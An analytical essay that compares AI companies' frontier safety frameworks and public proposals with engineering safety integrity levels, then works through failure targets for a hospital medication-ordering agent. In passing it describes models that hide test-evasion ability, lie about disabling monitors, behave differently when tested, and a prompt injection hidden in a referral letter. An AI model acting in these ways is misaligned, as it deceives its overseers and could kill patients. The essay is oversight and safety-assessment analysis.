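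The safeguards depend on the model and how OpenAI distributes it. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added more safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, staff record why and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasoning. Like the commitments that Khlaaf and Myers West criticise, the rule does not specify a probability.

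OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. A model reaches Tier 2 partly by being able to evade tests reliably. If such a model hid that ability, the tests would put it in Tier 1. OpenAI would then have to infer the ability from evidence the model had no reason or no means to hide, such as its performance in earlier stages of training.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels began as a similar ladder. Under the 2025 version of its policy, a model that could give someone with a basic technical background significant help with weapons needed stronger protection against theft and misuse. For risks from misaligned models, *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a requirement for "an affirmative case" that Anthropic has identified the most immediate risks and reduced them to acceptable levels. In the third version, of February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own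 if its safeguards fall short. This version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts more weight on regular public risk reports.

Google DeepMind's version of September 2025 uses Critical Capability Levels, with lower "alert thresholds" that warn the company before a model reaches one. If the critical level corresponded to a score of 60% on some test, for instance, the company might set the alert at 40%. An alert leads to a response plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans* says an internal safety council or similar body must approve this plan. The company also reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical level.

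All three companies therefore rely on their own people to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, a critique of Anthropic's policy, asks whether different observers would measure the same thing in the same way. If one team gave a model hacking tools and spent a month improving its prompts, while another only asked it questions, the two teams could honestly put the same model in different tiers.

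### xAI's numerical limits

xAI's framework of August 2025 did give numbers. The company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, and was dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a benchmark called MASK. MASK finds out what a model gives as the answer to a neutral question, then puts it under pressure to say something else.

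These limits are easy to check. By the rule of three, a model that answers none of 60 restricted queries meets the first limit with 95% confidence. But the limit applies to a set of test queries, so the result depends on who wrote them. If half the set consists of crude requests that any model would refuse, a model can answer almost one in ten of the harder ones and still pass. If the deployed model then receives 1,000 requests a day like those in the test, it could answer up to 50 of them. The number of attacks that follow depends on who is asking and whether they could have found the answer elsewhere.

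The MASK limit is much looser, since a model that lies in 49% of the cases passes. Like other tests built to provoke failure, MASK may overstate the problem, and the model could lie far less often in ordinary use. The limit also doesn't restrict the lies that matter most for control. A model could be honest about history but lie whenever an engineer asked whether it had switched off a monitor, and it might still score well on MASK. Neither number is a risk threshold in Koessler and colleagues' sense, because neither measures the likelihood of harm.

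### How close the tiers are to SILs

Feakins and colleagues call the companies' tiers a "potential analogue" of SILs. They say one large difference is that industry standards usually underpin a SIL, while the tiers came from voluntary commitments.

| Feature | SIL | Company tier |
|---|---|---|
| What is graded | The required reliability of one safety function | What a model can do, or help someone do |
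| Basis of the grade | A tolerable accident frequency and the rate of demands | Threat scenarios, test scores and judgement |
| Effect of a higher grade | A stricter failure rate and more rigorous development | Stronger safeguards and protection against theft |
| Failure rate attached | Yes | Usually none |
| Who sets the scheme | An international standards committee | The developer, within any legal requirements |
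| Who checks | An assessor, who must be more independent at higher levels | Mainly the developer, with some outside testers |

The first row matters most. A tier grades the source of the danger, so it belongs with the hazard analysis that engineers do before they assign a SIL. Saying that a model is in Tier 2 for biological weapons is like saying that a vessel holds enough chlorine to kill the neighbours. The engineer still has to work out how reliable the shut-off valve must be. In the hypothetical example above, the counterpart of a SIL is the requirement that safeguards fail against at most one attacker in nine.

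The last row shows how much independent checking of AI companies still has to improve. IEC 61508 accepts an independent person as the assessor at SIL 1 but requires an independent organisation at SIL 4. Outsiders have so far found it easier to examine AI companies' documents than their safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored each company's policy against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A high score would show that a company had made the right commitments, but not that its safeguards worked.

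Feakins and colleagues suggest industry standards for the separate hazards within each tier, much as ISO 26262 gives every carmaker the same ASILs. They acknowledge the long-standing reservations about SILs but think equivalent standards could make developers' processes and measurements clearer. A shared standard would at least let people compare two companies' Tier 2 models. But it could repeat the weakness Bishop found in IEC 61508, by listing safeguards for each tier without evidence of how much they reduce risk.

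In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute says it wants to work out good practice with developers, which could later inform formal standards. It says it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

### Compared with what?

To meet the description of Tier 2 for biological weapons, a model's help must be meaningful compared with unlimited access to the tools that existed in 2021. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to some baseline, so the choice of baseline can change the model's tier.

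If the baseline is whatever other companies already offer, ten companies could in turn release models that each raise the yearly chance of an attack by 10% over the previous one. Each company could truthfully say that its own model added only a little, but the chance would end up about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) what it was at the start. With a 2021 baseline, the later companies would have to count the whole increase.

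The fixed baseline also has a drawback. If a free model already gives a novice the same help, a company that withholds its own model prevents few attacks, even if that model offers far more help than the 2021 baseline. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change publicly and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

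Both figures are worth keeping. The increase since 2021 measures how much danger AI has added in total, which is what a regulator of the whole industry needs to limit. The increase over today's alternatives measures how much danger one company's safeguards can still prevent. A company that reports only the second figure can justify careless practices by pointing to careless competitors.

### What does "low" mean?

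Developers often describe risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, in 2025, called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". In November 2026 the company rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. A reader can't tell from these descriptions whether the risk doubled, rose a hundredfold or stayed the same.

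Other fields have assigned very different numbers to such words. American aircraft regulators have used "extremely improbable" for a catastrophic failure that happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "exceptionally unlikely" for anything with a probability below 1%. An aircraft engineer and a climate scientist could agree that a risk was low while their estimates of it differed by a factor of millions.

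If nobody can justify a precise figure, calling a risk "low" may be more honest than giving one. But the people who chose "low" over "moderate" must have had some range in mind. Anthropic could publish that range, for example "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 over the next year", along with the assumption that most affects the estimate. A range that wide would look embarrassing, but a regulator would learn more from it than from "low".

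### Safety cases before training

A threshold that applies only at release comes too late for some failures. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an internal research model. Feakins and colleagues make the related complaint that safety cases for advanced AI mostly argue that a finished model passed its tests. An aircraft maker's safety case instead relies on engineering decisions from the start of the design, with tests as one part of the evidence.

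OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" for now, because new and complex behaviour at each level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

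According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documents must cover the training, the sandbox and the monitoring. A second person then looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

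The automatic pause is the part most like a safety function in IEC 61508. It has a defined trigger and action, so OpenAI could give it a PFD and test it by planting alerts. If the run continued after two of 100 planted alerts, the estimated PFD would be 0.02. That estimate would not account for misbehaviour that never raised an alert.

The rest of the scheme depends on judgement. The dissenting report should help, since its writer's job is to find faults rather than defend the run. But the reviewers with vetoes are company executives with an interest in finishing the model. According to 卜, OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to check the argument and plans to hold senior leaders responsible for it in their performance reviews. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

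### Public rules on acceptable risk

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must explain how it decides whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It normally has to define measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty about the tests and safeguards. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

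So the code requires a developer to have a limit and keep to it, but lets the developer choose the limit, which can leave the acceptable level of risk undefined. For example, a sample policy called *Safety & Security Framework* describes an unacceptable tier as a level at which the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. The developer uses test results, threat scenarios and the scale and probability of the harm to decide whether a model has reached that tier. This definition is circular unless someone specifies what scale and probability of harm are unacceptable.

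British legislators have noticed the same gap. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report of 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in how Britain deals with AI. The first is the need to define the harms and acceptable risks. Others include the need for independent checks on safety claims and for a power to stop a developer.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from the same month, would have the government set the tiers instead of the companies. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define common hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control within six months, and specify safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, as they do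 at large banks, with full access to the companies' models. AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would also have to pass independent tests before use.

The proposal changes who sets the scheme and who checks it. It includes no permitted failure rate, and neither of the schemes it copies is based on one. The Department of Energy grades a nuclear facility by how far the harm from an uncontrolled release could reach, from the immediate area to beyond the site. Biosafety levels match laboratory precautions to the organism, and at the highest level staff wear air-supplied suits or work through sealed cabinets.

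Both schemes start from a hazard that people can identify with some confidence, such as a measured quantity of plutonium in a building or a known virus in a laboratory freezer. An AI developer knows only what its testers have got a model to do so far, and the model may become more dangerous when someone connects it to new tools. Like a security level, an AI hazard level would therefore need to be reassessed regularly, and also whenever the model's tools change.

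## Setting a graded target for an AI agent: a worked example

The developers' tiers don't include a failure rate that a hospital could apply to its medicine-ordering agent, so the hospital has to work one out. Suppose a group of hospitals wants an agent to draft 10 million medication orders a year. An ordinary program, the dose-limit check, compares the dose in each draft with a maximum for the drug and the patient's weight. A public body has decided that the agent may cause at most 0.1 deaths a year. All the figures for this group are invented.

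Tolerable rate of fatal orders = 0.1 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1 in 100 million

If the check misses one lethal draft in 1,000, the agent can make 1,000 times as many lethal errors as the hospitals can tolerate.

Agent's limit = 1,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 1 in 100,000

By the rule of three, the agent then needs 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 representative trials without a lethal error, compared with 300 million if there were no check. The check's failure rate also needs evidence, such as a test in which it blocks all of 3,000 planted lethal orders.

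At its limit, the agent would draft 100 lethal orders a year, and the check would let one through every ten years. This assumes that every order that gets through kills someone, which is cautious because nurses would catch some of them.

### When the agent and the check read the same record

Suppose a clerk enters a child's weight as 60 kg instead of 16 kg. The agent calculates the dose from the false weight, and the check approves it for the same reason. If 1% of the agent's lethal errors defeat the check in this way, the share that gets through is

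0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.011

or about one in 91 instead of one in 1,000. The agent's limit becomes eleven times stricter.

| Share of lethal errors that also defeat the check | Agent's limit | Faultless trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1.1 million | 3.3 million |
| 5% | 1 in 5.1 million | 15 million |

Improving the check would hardly help. Even if it missed one ordinary error in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the limit in the third row would only ease to about 1 in a million. The group would do better to give the check its own source for the weight, such as scales that send their reading directly to it.

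The 1% would also be hard to measure. An agent at its limit drafts about nine lethal orders a year, so at 1% a shared error would occur about once in eleven years. Testers would have to plant wrong records in the trials and check the answers against the patient's true details.

In a Utah pilot, the company Doctronic runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), patients photograph their pill bottle or an old label, and the system compares it with prescription data from a second, outside source, Surescripts. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considers whether to also require access to the patient's existing health record. A State of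 Utah presentation lists better health-record requirements among the pilot's improvements.

### What can invalidate the result

Suppose the agent passes its 3.3 million trials and goes into use.

**A model update** invalidates the last step, because the trials tested the old version. Repeating them would cost £33,000 at a penny each, but the group may not know it needs to repeat them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications depend on models that other companies maintain and can change without notice. The group would need a contract that keeps the current version in place until the group has tested the next one.

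**A shift in patients** invalidates the same step, because the trials no longer resemble the real orders. Suppose all the agent's lethal errors involve patients with kidney failure, who account for 2% of orders. If the group takes over several dialysis centres and these patients' share rises to 10%, expected deaths rise from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, even though nobody has changed the agent. The check's miss rate may also change if its maximum doses were set for healthy kidneys.

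**A faulty version in every hospital** makes the first step invalid, because that step spreads the deaths over a year of separate orders. The group places about 27,000 orders a day. If a new version makes one in 100 of them lethal, it drafts 270 lethal orders on its first day and about three patients die, which is as many as the target allows in thirty years. If the group installs a new version every month, no more than one version in 360 can be this bad, even if the agent causes no other deaths.

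The check can help here in a way the calculation leaves out. At 270 lethal drafts a day, it would block one about every five minutes, compared with one every six weeks normally. A rule that stopped the agent after the third block would limit the episode to about 15 minutes and 0.03 expected deaths, provided the fault did not also make the check less reliable.

**A planted instruction** invalidates the middle step. Someone could hide a line in a referral letter that makes the agent enter a false patient weight before it orders the drug. The check's miss rate no longer applies, because the attacker has chosen an error that the check always misses. Ten such letters could cause as many failures as the target allows in a century. The group therefore needs a separate target for how much effort an attack must take.

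The Utah office had to consider both kinds of risk. Its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, describes an outside test that found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate attack. The office judged that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and it said hard stops prevent the unauthorised supply of controlled drugs. The hard stops protect better against an attacker because they don't depend on the user being typical.

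**An agent that behaves differently when tested** also invalidates the last step. If it drafts lethal orders ten times as often on the wards as in the trials, it will cause one death a year however many trials it has passed. The group could detect this from the check's log, which would show about 90 blocked lethal orders a year instead of the expected nine or so. The log would not show lethal errors that the check cannot recognise.

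### Putting the number on the dose check

The group could avoid most of this testing by making a much weaker claim about the agent. If it claimed only that the agent drafts at most one lethal order in 1,000, it would need 3,000 trials to support the claim, but the check could then miss at most one lethal order in 100,000.

A strict failure limit is easier to apply to the check than to the agent. Engineers can read the check's code, test it with 300,000 planted lethal orders, and leave it unchanged when the developer updates the model. The agent could fail a hundred times as often as the 1 in 100,000 allowed in the first calculation and still stay within its new limit.

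But at that limit the agent would draft 10,000 lethal orders a year, and if the check missed 1% of them because it relied on the same wrong record, 100 patients would die. Redmill explains that IEC 61508 prefers a protection system separate from the equipment and its controls. He adds that engineers need a very strong argument for independence before they can multiply the two failure rates, and this approach depends almost entirely on that argument.

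The check also stops only the errors it was written to catch. A dose limit would allow the wrong drug at a normal dose, so the group would need more checks for allergies, interactions and mistaken identity, each with its own false alarms. The pedestrian monitor that Yang and Wang tested raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but they calculate that its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, the group's checks would block about 1,000 correct orders a day. Some patients would get urgent drugs late, and staff would soon learn to override the blocks.

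### Narrowing what the agent may order

Khlaaf proposes extending the operational design domain from self-driving cars to AI in general. Developers and auditors would assess each use separately, much as aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design for stated conditions. The domain description would cover the application, the users, the data and the system's connections to other systems.

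The group might limit its agent to tablets from a fixed list for adults with normal kidneys. This excludes the patients with kidney failure who caused the trouble above and leaves testers far fewer kinds of order to cover. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) adds two requirements from the automotive standard ISO 21448. The system must detect when it has left its domain and then fall back to something safe.

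In a Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI system may renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It may not start or change a treatment or renew a controlled drug, and the company left out injections for safety. The list still includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause fatal bleeding, so even a short list of routine drugs needs a target for lethal errors.

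Ordinary software can enforce a list of drugs exactly, but other boundaries depend on the AI. A second Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, covers renewals of psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce says Legion's system must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects pregnancy, mania or suicidal thoughts. If the system misses mania, it will carry on outside its domain without any warning, so the rate at which it misses such cases needs its own limit.

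A narrow domain leaves more work to people. If the restrictions excluded 4 million of the group's 10 million orders and each took a doctor two minutes, the hospitals would need about 133,000 hours of doctors' time a year, or about 80 full-time doctors. Those doctors would make errors too. There is also commercial pressure to widen the domain, and Doctronic hopes to add drugs once it has shown that the system is safe. Each addition needs its own evidence, because a good record with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence that the system would be safe with insulin.

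### Capping the claim for any one function

In 1996, the British defence standard 00-56 capped the reliability that developers could claim for a function, and the cap was lower for each lower SIL. For a SIL 3 function, for instance, they could claim nothing better than "occasional" failures. According to Redmill, the standard also allowed two independent SIL 3 components to form a SIL 4 function if a SIL 4 part combined them.

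Suppose a regulator set similar caps for the hospitals, so that nobody could claim that an AI agent makes fewer than one lethal error in 10,000 orders, or that a single checking program misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those errors. With both at their caps, the group could claim no better than one fatal order in 10 million, which is ten times too many. It would have to add a third function that catches at least nine in ten of the remaining errors, such as a pharmacist who reviews orders for the drugs most likely to kill.

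The cap protects the group against overconfidence in its trials. The agent's claim needs only 30,000 trials to support it, so if the group runs 3 million without a fault and they turn out to have missed something, the hospitals will not have relied on the lower failure rate those trials seemed to show. The cap also reveals the problem with the shared record. If 1% of errors defeat the check, the third function would have to catch all but one in 110 of the remaining errors. That is far more than anyone should credit to a pharmacist reading the same screen, so the group would have to fix the record first.

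If 500,000 orders a year need a pharmacist's review and each review takes a minute, the third function takes about 8,300 hours of pharmacists' time a year. A cap also gives no credit for reliability beyond it, so making the agent 100 times more reliable saves the hospitals nothing, and they may choose the cheapest agent that reaches the cap. The regulator also has to set the cap with little evidence about how much confidence in such agents is justified.

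### Widening use in stages

Utah's pilots all start small and reduce doctors' role as evidence accumulates. The third, reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), lets a system from the company Nolla issue initial prescriptions for acne.

| Pilot | First stage | Second stage | Later | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients, with a doctor's review before the pharmacy gets the order | 1,000 patients, with every case reviewed afterwards | 5–10% of renewals reviewed each month | Benchmarks without a stated pass mark |
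| Legion | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | Random samples each month | Over 98% agreement with doctors, then over 99% |
| Nolla | 100 patients, with two doctors' approval | Up to 500 patients, reviewed at least weekly | 10% sample each month | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and state approval |

These stages are long enough to find common faults. If none of Nolla's first 600 patients has a serious adverse event, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is 1 in 200. That may be reasonable for acne, but it is about 5,500 times looser than the limit for the hospitals' agent.

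Agreement with doctors is also a different measure from safety. In Doctronic's first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, and a first or second reviewer approved 97%. According to the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. An agent as good as a typical doctor could fail a 98% agreement test in areas where doctors often disagree. Another agent could pass with 99% agreement even if the remaining 1% included a fatal dose. The American College of Physicians objected in June 2026 that agreement rates alone do not establish that the system is safe to use independently. The Utah office also receives a risk rating for each disagreement, and none in its status report was above "minor-to-moderate". These ratings are more useful for setting a target, but a few hundred cases cannot show how often a lethal error would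 occur.

Staging has at least slowed the rollout. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the state's medical board, which wanted the pilot suspended, that Doctronic must show consistent safety before the second stage. Seven months after the pilot began, doctors were still approving every renewal.

The hospital group could link the size of each stage to its target. After n faultless orders, the agent's rate of lethal errors could still be as high as 3 ÷ n, and 1.1% of those errors would get past the check. To keep the expected deaths within 0.1 a year even in that case, the group may allow about

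0.1 ÷ (0.011 × 3 ÷ n) ≈ 3n

orders in the next year, or three times as many as it has already seen. Suppose it starts with 30,000 simulated trials and never finds a lethal draft.

| Year | Faultless orders so far | Orders allowed this year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 91,000 |
| 2 | 121,000 | 370,000 |
| 3 | 490,000 | 1.5 million |
| 4 | 2 million | 6 million |
| 5 | 7.9 million | 10 million, which is full use |

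This is a slow way to introduce an agent. Someone would also have to check every order for lethal errors, and a model update in the third year could send the group back to the first row. Most of the evidence comes from simulated trials, so the early wards are most useful for testing whether the simulation is realistic. If 91,000 real orders include three lethal drafts of a kind that never appeared in 3.3 million simulated ones, the group should stop trusting the simulation.

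### An assistant with no fixed use

A public, general-purpose chat assistant has no equivalent of the 10 million orders. Its developer could count conversations, but the mix of subjects keeps changing, so the first division in the calculation has no stable denominator. Khlaaf argues that a general model without a defined domain has so many applications that assessing its risk becomes intractable.

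The four approaches run into the same difficulty when applied to a general-purpose assistant. A dose check works because every order passes through one program as a drug, an amount and a patient. When an assistant gives a dangerous dose in the middle of a paragraph, a fixed rule has no field to check, so another model has to interpret the text. A developer who restricts the assistant to a few subjects no longer has a general-purpose product. A cap on the claim for the model requires a second function, but nobody can specify that function without knowing which harm it must prevent. Staged release finds the faults that matter to the first million users, but the next million may want the assistant for something new.

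Limits and targets are easier to set for the assistant's tools. If the assistant can send money only through one payment program, engineers can give that program a daily limit, a list of permitted recipients and a target failure rate, all of which apply regardless of the conversation that led to the payment.
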